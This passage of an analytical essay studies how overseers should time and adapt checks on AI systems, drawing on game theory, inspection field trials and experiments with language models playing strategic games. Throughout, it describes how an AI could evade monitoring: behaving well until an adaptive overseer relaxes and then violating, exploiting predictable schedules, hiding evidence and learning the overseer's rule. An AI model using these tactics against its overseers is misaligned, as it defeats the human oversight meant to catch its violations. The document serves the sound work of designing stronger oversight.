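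Some of their algorithms therefore assume that the opponent's memory fades. If two histories end with the same L rounds, the probability of a move after one may differ from its probability after the other only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse. For two players, one theorem requires γ to be at most 1/8. With L = 0 and γ = 1/8, an AI that violates with probability 8 percent after one history must violate with probability between 7 and about 9.1 percent after every other history, including one in which the overseer has just caught it. Such an AI hardly reacts to checks. The assumption also excludes tit for tat.

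Another of their algorithms allows much stronger reactions, but it assumes that the AI remembers a fixed number of rounds, makes every move at least occasionally, and changes its strategy slowly. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the average regret that the overseer accepts, so halving the regret takes 16 times as many rounds. The algorithm also uses the probabilities of the AI's moves after each possible history, while an ordinary overseer sees only the moves that the AI makes. An overseer might be able to estimate these probabilities by running copies of the AI on invented histories, as long as the AI can't tell the tests from the real game.

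### When only checks produce data

An overseer can also relax too much because it lacks information. Learning from past checks can help it decide where to look. Before New York City used data to search for illegally divided apartments, inspectors found conditions bad enough to clear the building in 13 percent of the cases they followed up. Afterwards, the figure was over 70 percent. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) use this example in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* to introduce a less encouraging result about deciding when to look.

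In their model, the world switches at random between high risk and low risk, for example as attackers discover security holes and engineers close them. Opportunities for violations arise only when the risk is high. The overseer can't see the risk level and learns about it only by catching violations or by looking and finding none. Suppose the risk is high half of the time and switches once a month on average. When it is high, four opportunities arise per month, and for now assume that somebody takes each one. The overseer loses 1 for each missed violation and 1.5 per month for full monitoring.

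An overseer who ignores all data will monitor fully and lose 1.5 per month, because without monitoring the average loss would be 2. If the overseer uses the data, they monitor fully after a catch and relax once the probability of high risk has fallen to 37.5 percent, where the expected loss from violations, 4 × 0.375, equals the cost of full monitoring. If they then stopped monitoring, the estimate would rise again, because the risk might have returned unnoticed. They therefore settle at 27 percent of full monitoring, which holds the estimate steady. This saves 1.1 per month in monitoring costs but adds 1.1 in losses from violations. The data brings no gain, because the overseer never learns that the risk is low enough to make stopping worthwhile.

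Che and colleagues show that the data becomes valuable if the overseer also considers how each check will inform later decisions. This overseer keeps monitoring fully for longer, even when the checks' immediate benefits don't justify them. Data that arrives without active checks, such as whistleblower reports, can also make the simpler policy worthwhile, because the overseer can keep learning while not monitoring.

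Valuing information also helps an overseer deter violations. Suppose each opportunity goes to a different AI, which violates only if it expects less than 30 percent of full monitoring. An overseer who could commit to slightly more than 30 percent would deter every violation and lose about 0.45 per month. Without commitment, an overseer who ignores the data loses 1.5 per month. The AIs violate at 75 percent of their opportunities, which is just enough to make monitoring at 30 percent worthwhile. An overseer who values information has another reason to monitor, so fewer violations are enough to sustain the monitoring. The loss falls below 1.5, but it stays above 0.45 because the overseer has nothing to learn unless some AIs still violate.

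The gain from exploring disappears if the AIs see the same record of past catches, because they can then work out the overseer's current estimate and adjust their violations to it. An overseer who relies on learning should therefore keep the detection record private, while one who wants to deter violations by committing to an inspection rate should publish that rate.

### Teaching the overseer

In that model, each AI acts too rarely to influence what the overseer learns. But a single AI that meets the same overseer every day can choose its moves partly to shape what the overseer learns. Deng and colleagues call such a player an optimiser and ask how much it can gain from a no-regret learner.

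The optimiser can always get about as much as if it had committed to a strategy first and the learner had then responded. It plays that strategy in every round, with a small change that makes the desired response strictly the best one. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can respond differently in only a negligible share of rounds. The theorem assumes that the learner has no option that the others always match or beat. Heavy inspection in the speeding game breaks this assumption, but the conclusion still holds there. A driver who speeds every day teaches the chief to inspect lightly and gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, so the overseer, by adapting, has given the AI the first mover's advantage.

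Several learning overseers can be harder to steer than one. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives examples in which two learners settle into a pattern with each other that leaves the optimiser with less than this payoff, although the optimiser still has a weaker guarantee.

An optimiser playing against multiplicative weights, or many similar algorithms, can sometimes get more than it could by committing to any strategy. Here is an example from Deng and colleagues, with labels added to fit oversight and one small payoff set to 0.1. The overseer's payoff comes first.

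| | AI behaves | AI violates |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Strict check | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| No check | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The AI profits only if it violates when there is no check. If it commits to violating more than half the time, the overseer responds with strict checks and the AI gets −2. If it violates less often, it gets at most 0. So the AI can't earn more than 0 by committing.

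Suppose instead that the AI behaves for 500 rounds and then violates for 500. The overseer always picks the option with the highest running total, which is roughly what multiplicative weights does in a long game.

| After round | Total for routine check | Total for strict check | Total for no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The overseer uses routine checks during the first half. Within 50 rounds of the violations starting, routine checks no longer have the highest total. Strict checks would now be the best response, but their total is still far below zero because they were useless in the first half. The overseer therefore stops checking, and the AI earns 2 per round for the remaining 450 rounds, averaging 0.9 over the whole game.

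The overseer earns 0 in total, and no single option would have earned more, so the external regret is zero. The algorithm has met its guarantee even though the AI has exploited it. Deng and colleagues show that an AI can steer any learner of this type, because it can predict the learner's next move almost entirely from the running totals.

### Regret within subsets of rounds

Swap regret shows the mistake in this example. For each option, it compares what the overseer earned in the rounds where it used that option with what another option would have earned in those same rounds. The overseer skipped the check in 450 rounds, and the AI violated in all of them. Strict checks would have earned 450 in those rounds, so the swap regret is 450.

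Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't get more than its commitment payoff from a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. Across all the rounds in which the overseer used a given option, the AI played some mix of moves. The option must be nearly a best response to that mix, or the overseer would have swap regret. The AI therefore earns no more in those rounds than it could have earned by committing to the mix. This is true for every option, and so for the whole game. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with the stronger property that average swap regret goes to zero.

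If the overseer has only two options, A and B, every no-regret algorithm also has no swap regret. The only possible swaps are replacing A with B, replacing B with A, or doing both, and the regret for doing both is the sum of the other two. So the AI can't use the trick above in the two-log audit or the speeding game. This helps the police chief little, because a chief with no swap regret still drifts to light inspection, and the driver's payoff is capped only at what the driver gets by moving first, which is 1.

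*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning algorithms for a player who doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every optimiser and clearly better against some. In some games, another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights. No algorithm dominates an algorithm that has no swap regret, and all such algorithms give an optimiser the same set of possible long-run outcomes.

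The speeding game shows that an algorithm can be undominated and still do far worse than an alternative against some opponents. Against drivers who respond to incentives, a chief who learns with no swap regret gets 0.2, while one who commits to a fixed 21 percent chance of inspecting heavily gets 0.937. Against drivers who speed whatever happens, the learner gets 0.2 and the committed chief gets 0.198, and only because of this 0.002 difference does commitment not dominate learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also point to games in which both players gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the other can manipulate, so avoiding swap regret isn't always best.

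### Is manipulation too hard to compute?

The two-phase plan above is easy to find, but the best plan in a large game may not be. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find a nearly best plan against multiplicative weights in every game. In the worst case, any such method falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round, however long the game. The number of moves in these games grows with the number of rounds, though it can grow very slowly.

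This hardness result gives an overseer little protection. The proof builds on a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2, and where it is hard to find a route within 0.2 percent of the shortest. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient plan that gets the AI almost everything it could gain. Assos and colleagues also list cases in which others have found efficient methods, including games where both players have only two moves and games against learners with a small memory. An AI can also do harm without the best plan, as long as it finds one that gains it more than honest work would.

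### What is safe to adapt?

When the AI's gain is the overseer's loss, as in the choice between two logs, an overseer can safely learn where to look. Even if the AI changes its habits to mislead the overseer, it can't push the overseer's long-run success rate below one half. Learning how much to look is less safe, because the AI can behave well until the checks get lighter and then exploit them. Avoiding swap regret prevents some of this manipulation, but it doesn't stop the overseer from relaxing its checks.

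The two kinds of adaptation can be combined. Suppose the police chief uses multiplicative weights to choose among several inspection lotteries, each inspecting heavily at least 21 percent of the time. The algorithm still drifts towards the lightest option, but it stops at 21 percent, where drivers keep to the limit and the chief averages 0.937. The chief can also use the algorithm to choose which roads to watch. The chief still can't set the minimum from the drivers' behaviour alone, because far-sighted drivers may behave misleadingly, as described earlier.

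## Should checks come at predictable times?

A police chief who inspects heavily on 21 percent of days still has to choose which days. In the speeding game, choosing at random each day works better than following a timetable, because drivers who know the timetable will speed whenever heavy inspection isn't scheduled. The same reasoning applies to any check that reveals only what the AI is doing at that moment. Edward Lazear analysed this kind of check, though not for AI, in 2006.

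Suppose a violation is unprofitable whenever the chance of a check is at least 20 percent. To deter violations on each of ten days, the overseer needs a 20 percent chance of a check every day, or two checks on average. A higher chance on any day would be wasted, and a lower one would make a violation that day profitable. With announced dates, the overseer would need ten checks. Each day's draw also has to be independent of the others, like the fresh coin tosses described earlier. If the overseer picked two of the ten days at random, the AI could violate freely once both checks were done.

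Random timing stops working when checks are too scarce. If one check is spread evenly over ten days, the chance of a check is 10 percent per day, and the AI violates every day. The overseer does better to announce five of those days and check on one of them at random. The chance on each announced day is then 20 percent, and the AI complies on those days and violates on the other five. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) summarise Lazear as concluding that monitoring should be predictable if it is very costly and random otherwise.

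### Checking to learn and checking to deter

Varas and colleagues study a firm whose quality changes over time and is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort. The firm's income depends on its reputation, meaning the public's belief about its present quality. Each inspection reveals that quality to everyone. There are no fines, so the firm makes an effort only because an inspection might soon show the result.

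If the regulator cares only about effort, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an inspection at any moment is the same however long it has been since the last one. The firm then can't use the time since the last inspection to predict the next. With fixed dates, the firm has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and a strong reason to make one just before the next.

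If the regulator mainly wants information, for example to find a safety hazard before it causes a disaster, fixed inspection dates are better than random ones. Suppose quality drops from high to low at a rate of 0.2 per month and recovers at a rate of 0.8 per month. One week after an inspection that found high quality, the chance that quality is low is 4 percent. It rises to 13 percent after a month and 19 percent after three months, and it never exceeds 20 percent. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from a second inspection after a week, and a random schedule sometimes puts inspections that close together.

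When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list from which it picks firms at random, regardless of how long they have been on it. The regulator eventually stops waiting because its uncertainty about a firm levels off, so further delay adds little to what an inspection can reveal.

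Varas and colleagues give real examples of both random and fixed inspection times. Inspectors usually visit restaurants at random, since a restaurant could easily clean up for an announced visit. US aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. The model leaves out direct penalties, but Varas and colleagues expect that including them would favour fixed dates, because the regulator would rely less on the timing of inspections to motivate the firm.

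### When shirking changes how long a project lasts

Some checks also uncover past misconduct, for instance because the AI's actions leave permanent logs. Suppose the overseer ends a project as soon as a check shows that the AI has ever shirked. If shirking doesn't affect how long the project would otherwise last, checks at fixed dates work as well as checks at random times with a constant hazard rate. Random timing loses the advantage it had in Lazear's case, because a later check would reveal any shirking on a day the AI knew was safe.

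If shirking does affect the project's length, one kind of timing requires less checking than the other. Suppose a research project earns the AI 1 per month for as long as it runs, whether or not the AI works. The project may end for unrelated reasons, at a rate of 0.1 per month. If the AI works, the project can also end in a breakthrough, at an additional rate of 0.1 per month. The project therefore lasts five months on average if the AI works and ten if it shirks. This gives the AI a reason to shirk even though working doesn't reduce what it earns each month.

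The overseer can remove this reason by announcing a check every 6.9 months. An AI that shirks until the first check earns 5 on average, the same as an AI that works. Half of all shirking projects last until that check, but only a quarter of honest ones do. Honest projects that finish earlier need no check, so the overseer needs just one check for every three projects.

Random dates would give up part of this advantage. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin to decide whether the first check comes after 2.2 months or after 16.1 months. A shirking project has an 80 percent chance of reaching the earlier date and a 20 percent chance of reaching the later one, which again average 50 percent. But for an honest project the chances are 64 and 4 percent, so the overseer has to carry out the first check on 34 percent of honest projects instead of 25 percent.

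In general, let a be the rate at which an honest project ends and b the rate at which a shirking one does. If an honest project is still running at time t with probability c = e^(−at), a shirking one is still running with probability

e^(−bt) = c^(b/a)

The overseer wants a low average c, which means few checks, and a high average c^(b/a), which means a strong threat. In the research project, b/a is ½. Because the square root is concave, randomising c lowers the average threat for a given number of checks, so a fixed date is best.

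If the AI's main task is to prevent breakdowns, the argument reverses. Suppose an AI guards a plant and earns 1 per month by working and 4 by shirking. The job ends for unrelated reasons at a rate of 0.1 per month, and shirking adds breakdowns at a further 0.1 per month. Now b/a is 2, and a distant check matters little to a shirking AI because the job will probably have ended by then. The square is convex, so the overseer wants to spread the checks out as far as possible, with some very early and others very late.

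The extreme version would be to check almost immediately with probability ½, and otherwise never. But an AI that got past the first moment would know it was safe and start to shirk. A constant hazard rate avoids this because the AI faces the same risk of being checked at every moment.

| | Research project | Guarding a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average length if the AI works | 5 months | 10 months |
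| Average length if the AI shirks and nobody checks | 10 months | 5 months |
| Fixed dates: time between checks | 6.9 months | 3.5 months |
| Fixed dates: average number of checks per project | 0.33 | 2.41 |
| Random dates: average time between checks | 10 months | 5 months |
| Random dates: average number of checks per project | 0.50 | 2.00 |

So fixed dates save a third of the checks in the research project, and random dates save a sixth at the plant. Both figures assume that the AI loses something when the project ends. An AI that doesn't care whether it keeps running can't be deterred by the threat of cancellation, however the checks are timed.

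### Checks that can miss something

A check may also miss past shirking. Suppose that shirking at the plant leaves evidence at a rate of 1 per month, so an AI that has shirked for half a month still has a 61 percent chance of passing. Two checks close together are then wasteful, because little new evidence can have built up between them. Fixed dates keep the checks apart, so they remain best for research projects and for maintenance jobs in which shirking raises the risk of a breakdown only slightly.

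At this plant the risk is high enough that the best schedule is mixed. After the AI passes a check, no checks occur for 2.4 months. Then there is a 60 percent chance of an immediate check. If none comes, the next one arrives at random at a rate of 0.3 per month. This schedule takes 2.42 checks per project on average, compared with 2.49 for the best fixed dates and 3.00 for the best constant hazard rate. Most of the reduction here comes from spacing the checks apart, and adding randomness reduces the number by only about 3 percent more.

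The schedule has the same shape as the holiday policy, but for a different reason. The regulator in Varas and colleagues' model waits because quality has had little time to change, while the overseer here waits because the AI has had little time to leave evidence.

Random timing is better again if the AI can make evidence of shirking disappear by working well for a while. With fixed dates, it could shirk for most of the interval and work well just before the check. If the evidence disappears quickly enough, the overseer should check at random times even when the AI's task is research.

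### How much does surprise matter in practice?

Theory can't settle how strongly real people respond to the timing of checks, and measuring this is hard because an inspector usually sees how people behave only during an inspection. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared surprise visits with expected ones at the same businesses. In Los Angeles County, many hotels, grocery stores and food courts contain several separate food businesses. Health inspectors sometimes visit only one of them on a given day and sometimes several. When they visit several, the businesses inspected later have probably noticed that an inspector is in the building.

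Makofske used 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses that had been inspected both on days when they were the only one visited and on days shared with other businesses. When a business was the only one inspected, inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations and 16 percent more of the most serious ones. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, since the first business visited on a shared day has no warning either. The comparison shows what people can tidy up at short notice, but not whether they learn to predict inspections over time.

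### The Chilean fish markets

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested this in a randomised trial. Chile bans catching or selling the overfished Pacific hake every September, when it breeds. Many street vendors sell it anyway. They travel in groups, called circuits, and set up in different neighbourhoods on set days of the week. In September 2015, the national fish service sent inspectors to 83 of the 106 circuits in the trial. A vendor caught with fresh hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

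The researchers varied the inspections in two ways. In 39 circuits, inspectors came on a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, while in the other 44 the days changed from week to week. Separately, 34 circuits got several visits a week, usually two, and 49 got only one. To find out what vendors did when no inspector was there, the researchers sent people on about 900 visits to pose as customers and ask for hake, even if none was on display.

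| Type of inspection | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with uninspected circuits |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 percentage points |
| Predictable | −6.0 percentage points |
| Once a week | −16.2 percentage points |
| More than once a week | −7.0 percentage points |

The evidence for unpredictability is fairly strong. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance in only about 4 percent of such trials. The corresponding figure for frequency is 28 percent, so the trial is only weak evidence that more visits did worse. Unpredictable inspections cost more to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but they cost $4.51 per fish saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable ones.

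Vendors learned both when the inspectors came and what they looked for. Vendors whose inspectors always visited the same market sold less hake there and more at their other markets. Vendors also began to keep hake in a cooler behind the stall, or to put it on ice and claim it was caught in August, before the ban. Frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for it. Few vendors used these tricks at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70 percent of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected circuits used them, and after a fourth visit almost all did.

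The tricks also spread by word of mouth. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, the shoppers found 4 percent of vendors selling hidden or frozen hake. They found none in uninspected markets farther away. An overseer who inspects only some of a group of AIs should therefore allow for the possibility that the others learn the tricks too.

The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence comparing schedules. The researchers hadn't specified these tests before the trial, and the fish service chose which market in each circuit to visit, partly for its own convenience. The trial also lasted only a month. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention that an Indian programme to punish absent nurses worked at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had learned to undermine it.

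The trial shows that people can find the gaps in an inspection system within weeks, but it doesn't show how long an AI would take. The vendors had to learn from their own encounters and from their neighbours. An AI may have read the inspection manual in training, or every copy of the AI may learn at once what one copy has found out. An AI may also forget everything between sessions, in which case the number of past inspections wouldn't matter.

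J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, reports in *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* that the fish service later made its inspections less predictable. It also reports that the government expanded a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake in September. In the trial, this campaign had reduced sales by about as much as inspections had overall, and vendors had not responded to it by hiding or freezing fish.

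### Why more checks can teach evasion

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the possible harm from frequent visits with a simple model. A vendor who hides hake expects to pay, on average,

F × q × (1 − g(Y))

where F is the fine, q is the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, Y is the number of visits so far, and g(Y) is the chance that hiding works during a visit. Each visit raises the vendor's estimate q, which discourages selling. But it also shows the vendor where inspectors look and what excuses they accept, so g(Y) rises too. The vendor learns this even from a visit on a day with no illegal fish in the stall.

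A simplified example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose one overseer checks an AI in 20 percent of rounds and another checks it in 10 percent. In both cases, the AI knows the rate, and by the fourth check it has learned to hide 70 percent of its violations from an inspector. On average, the fourth check comes in round 20 under the first overseer and round 40 under the second.

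| Stage of the game | Chance of catching a violation with 20 percent checks | With 10 percent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Rounds 20 to 40 | 6% | 10% |
| After round 40 | 6% | 3% |

From round 20 to round 40, the overseer who checks more often catches fewer violations, because the AI has already learned to avoid its checks. Once the AI has learned to avoid the other overseer's checks too, the higher rate is again twice as effective. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent visits also do worse only for a limited period. Frequent checks are therefore a problem mainly when the overseer needs results quickly, as in a one-month ban.

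The example also depends on the AI learning from the content of each check, which even perfectly random timing doesn't prevent. In the methods described earlier for learning an unknown rule, the AI learned mostly from the overseer's pattern of checks. If the AI can't observe how the overseer examines its work, for example because the overseer reads a copy of the logs on another system, this drawback of frequent checking largely disappears.

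### The inspection cycle in US nursing homes

US nursing homes have been inspected for decades. The law requires unannounced inspections at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Homes don't know the exact day, but 74 percent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. The chance of an inspection is close to zero for about 35 weeks and then climbs steeply. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) finds similar cycles in US inspections of mines, restaurants and public housing.

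Gandhi and colleagues built a single measure of homes' effort from daily payroll records for 2017 to 2019 and data on how often homes restrain patients or give them antipsychotic drugs. After an inspection, effort declines for about 20 weeks, during which inspectors may return to check whether the home has fixed any problems. It then stays low until the risk of the next inspection starts to rise. Effort picks up sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, which suggests that homes are responding to the inspection risk and not to something else that changes over the year.

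Deaths follow the same cycle. Patients are more likely to survive the next four weeks when effort is high, and an increase in effort of one standard deviation goes with 5.4 percent lower mortality. Gandhi and colleagues found no sign that homes have healthier patients at those times. Patients' predicted survival, based on their condition before admission, hardly changes over the cycle.

Effort rises quickly as the risk of inspection increases from zero to a modest level, and more slowly after that. Four weeks with a 2 percent risk each therefore produce more total effort than two weeks with no risk and two with 4 percent. Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and used it to estimate what other schedules would achieve. In the table, "information" means the share of the variation in homes' quality that the regulator can account for in an average week.

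| Schedule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant risk every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current timing, 25 percent more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

With the same number of inspections, a constant risk of inspection would save 92 more lives a year than the current timing. That 10 percent gain is about what the regulator would get from 10 percent more inspections. As Varas and colleagues' theory predicts, the regulator would lose a little information, because some homes would go a long time without an inspection. To prefer the current timing, the regulator would have to value each percentage point of information as highly as 62 lives a year.

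Extra inspections would also do slightly more good if their timing were unpredictable. According to the paper's table, 25 percent more inspections would save another 247 lives a year with unpredictable timing, compared with 226 otherwise. That makes the extra inspections about 9 percent more effective, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 50 percent.

No nursing home has faced a constant risk, so the 92 lives are a prediction. The model assumes that homes would respond to a constant risk as they now respond to a rising one. The study shows how people use a pattern they already know, but not how they discovered it or how long that took.

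Hiring and dismissing staff is expensive, so a nursing home that expects an inspection starts to improve weeks ahead, and its patients benefit in the meantime. An AI, by contrast, may be able to switch freely between good and bad conduct from one round to the next. If each check reveals only current conduct, such an AI would behave well only in the scheduled rounds, and fixed dates would lose even the limited benefit they have in nursing homes.

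## How far do these results apply to present AI systems?

An AI that can switch freely between good and bad conduct must still remember enough of the overseer's rule to switch at the right times. Most present AI agents are language models, whose working memory is mainly text. The model reads its instructions, the record of its work and its own notes as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the longest sequence it can read at once.

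A token can hold as many bits as it takes to pick one entry from the model's vocabulary. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied a model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so each token can hold up to 17.2 bits. Google has offered models with context windows of a million tokens since 2024. With the same vocabulary size, such a window holds up to 17.2 million bits, or about 2.2 megabytes.

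| What the AI has to store | Bits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Its place in a known rule with 1,000 states | 10 | 1 |
| A random list of 1,000 readings | 1,000 | 59 |
| The full table of a 1,000-state rule in the two-log audit | about 21,000 | about 1,220 |
| A random list of a million readings | 1,000,000 | about 58,000 |

The token counts assume perfect packing, which no model achieves. Ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, so a million tokens of it contain perhaps 4 million bits. But an AI doesn't need to pack anything to record each round in plain words. At about 20 tokens per round, a million-token window holds a complete record of 50,000 rounds. An agent that can also save files has room for billions of readings. The memory thresholds for random rules therefore offer no protection if the overseer's machine has a few thousand states and the game lasts long enough for the AI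 to learn the rule. A long list that the overseer uses only once, or a good cipher, still offers protection.

### Storing a rule and following it

A model may have enough memory to hold a rule and still be unable to follow it. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had language models work through finite-state machines step by step. Accuracy fell as the number of actions and the length of the input grew, and an early mistake about the current state led to more mistakes later. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that models that understood the description of an automaton still lost track of its state in long runs.

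Building an automaton is also harder for a model than recalling one. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), GPT-5.1 and two other models built correct automata for 84 to 90 percent of familiar problems, but for 21 to 59 percent of new problems when they got no special prompting.

These results matter less for an agent that can run code. A short program can track the current state of a 1,000-state machine without error, and the model only has to write the program once. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger.

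### Which patterns do models exploit?

The experiment closest to the theory is a rock-paper-scissors tournament in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). Four language models played 300-round games against each of 15 scripted opponents, and the researchers compared them with 411 people who had played the same opponents in an earlier study. Seven of the opponents follow a fixed rule in 90 percent of rounds. The table sorts these seven by how much each must remember.

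| The opponent's next move depends on | Cases to distinguish | People and GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's last move | 3 | win well above chance | win more often than people |
| Its own last move and the last result | 9 | near chance | above chance |
| Its own last two moves and the last result | 27 | near chance | near chance |

Gemini and GPT 5.1 came close to the best possible win rate sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the game went on. Its record of the opponent kept growing, but the model used that record less effectively.

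The hardest rule in the table is tiny by the theory's standards, since 27 cases fit into five bits. Its moves follow a pattern with only nine situations, defined by the last result and the opponent's last change of move. If these are equally common, each comes up about 33 times in 300 rounds. A program that counted what happened after each one would soon win about nine rounds in ten. So the models had enough memory and data, but they didn't search for the right pattern.

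To find out what the players did look for, Wang and colleagues used an AI system to search for short programs that predict each player's moves. The simplest program that predicts people well keeps three numbers, tracking how often the opponent has made each move. The programs for the two Gemini models keep nine, because they also take the opponent's previous move into account, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps 27. These programs predict the choices well, but the models may not work that way internally.

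The other eight opponents look for patterns in the player's moves, as a learning overseer would. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B scored worse than random play would have. Gemini and GPT 5.1 scored slightly better than random play, so they avoided exploitation but gained little.

Models have improved quickly at this game. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2024 study of ten-round games found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), an agent built on GPT-4o won about as often as people did against most opponents. The models that beat people in the tournament played their games in late 2025.

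### Working, shirking and being inspected

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk. An algorithm played the employer, who chooses whether to inspect, and adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. Each game lasted 150 rounds. The researchers also told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

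| Employee | Share of rounds worked | Average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.50 |

Without the extra instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which an adaptive inspector can easily punish. Adding the instruction brought GPT-4.1 up to the level of people. An overseer therefore shouldn't conclude that a model can't anticipate inspections just because it plays poorly under one prompt. GPT-5 reached that level without the instruction, and in a separate rock-paper-scissors experiment it outperformed people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication.

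### Getting stuck on a wrong guess

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player also has to decide whether to test the opponent. Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. The model saw only the last ten rounds and didn't know how long the game would last. Against an opponent that always cooperated, it usually recognised the strategy by rounds 11 to 20 and then betrayed in every round, which is the best response. In one game, it started betraying in round 8 and never cooperated again.

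The model did much worse against tit for tat, which it misidentified in almost half of the rounds. In 95 percent of those cases, it had reached the right answer earlier in its written reasoning and then dropped it. Once both players had betrayed each other for a while, the model tended to conclude that the opponent always betrays, so it kept betraying too.

The ten-round window makes this mistake hard to correct. Tit for tat, grim trigger and constant betrayal all leave the same record after ten rounds of mutual betrayal. The model could test for tit for tat by cooperating once and accepting one bad round, but it became more confident over time and rarely reconsidered.

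Models in 2025 were generally weak at choosing informative experiments. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, gave 19 models practice games against a hidden strategy before scoring them. Doubling the practice from 10 games to 20 hardly improved their scores. In two other tasks, on hidden circuits and ciphers, three strong models did about equally well whether they saw each answer immediately or only after asking all their questions, so they weren't using the answers to choose better questions. The theory's efficient learning methods depend on this skill, so such models would take longer to learn an unfamiliar rule than the bounds suggest. However, a model that knows one of these methods could run it as a program.

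### Can a language model toss a coin?

A language model may also be the overseer, and then it has to be unpredictable. Language models sample each token at random, so they might seem well suited to this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise.

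When the two probabilities were unequal, models that reasoned before answering almost always picked the likelier letter. Haiku and Gemini did so every time. An overseer built on a model that always picks the likelier option would never inspect if it were told to inspect one round in ten.

Showing the models their earlier choices made the totals look right but made the order predictable. With equal probabilities, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices. If an overseer switched logs this often in the two-log audit, the AI could hide each step in the log the overseer had just read. The overseer would then find between 1 and 20 percent of the steps instead of half.

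A random-number tool largely solves this problem. When Foster offered one, all six models used it for nearly every choice in this task. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce.

The tool helped less in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, where the models had to work out the right probabilities themselves. Gemma 4 consulted it in only 7 percent of its decisions in this game. Without the tool, Gemma had often calculated the correct probabilities and then chosen a single move anyway, in one case explaining, "But since I have to pick one". Even when the tool was available, an opponent who knew the habits of Gemma and three other models could earn 4 to 14 percent more against them than against ideal play. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

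Training seems to be part of the reason models randomize poorly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions are worse at sampling than their base models, although they can describe the right distribution accurately. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) likewise found that this kind of training makes models easier to beat in games that require unpredictability. A model can therefore help to set an inspection rate, as long as ordinary software draws the random number that decides each inspection and the model can't ignore the result.

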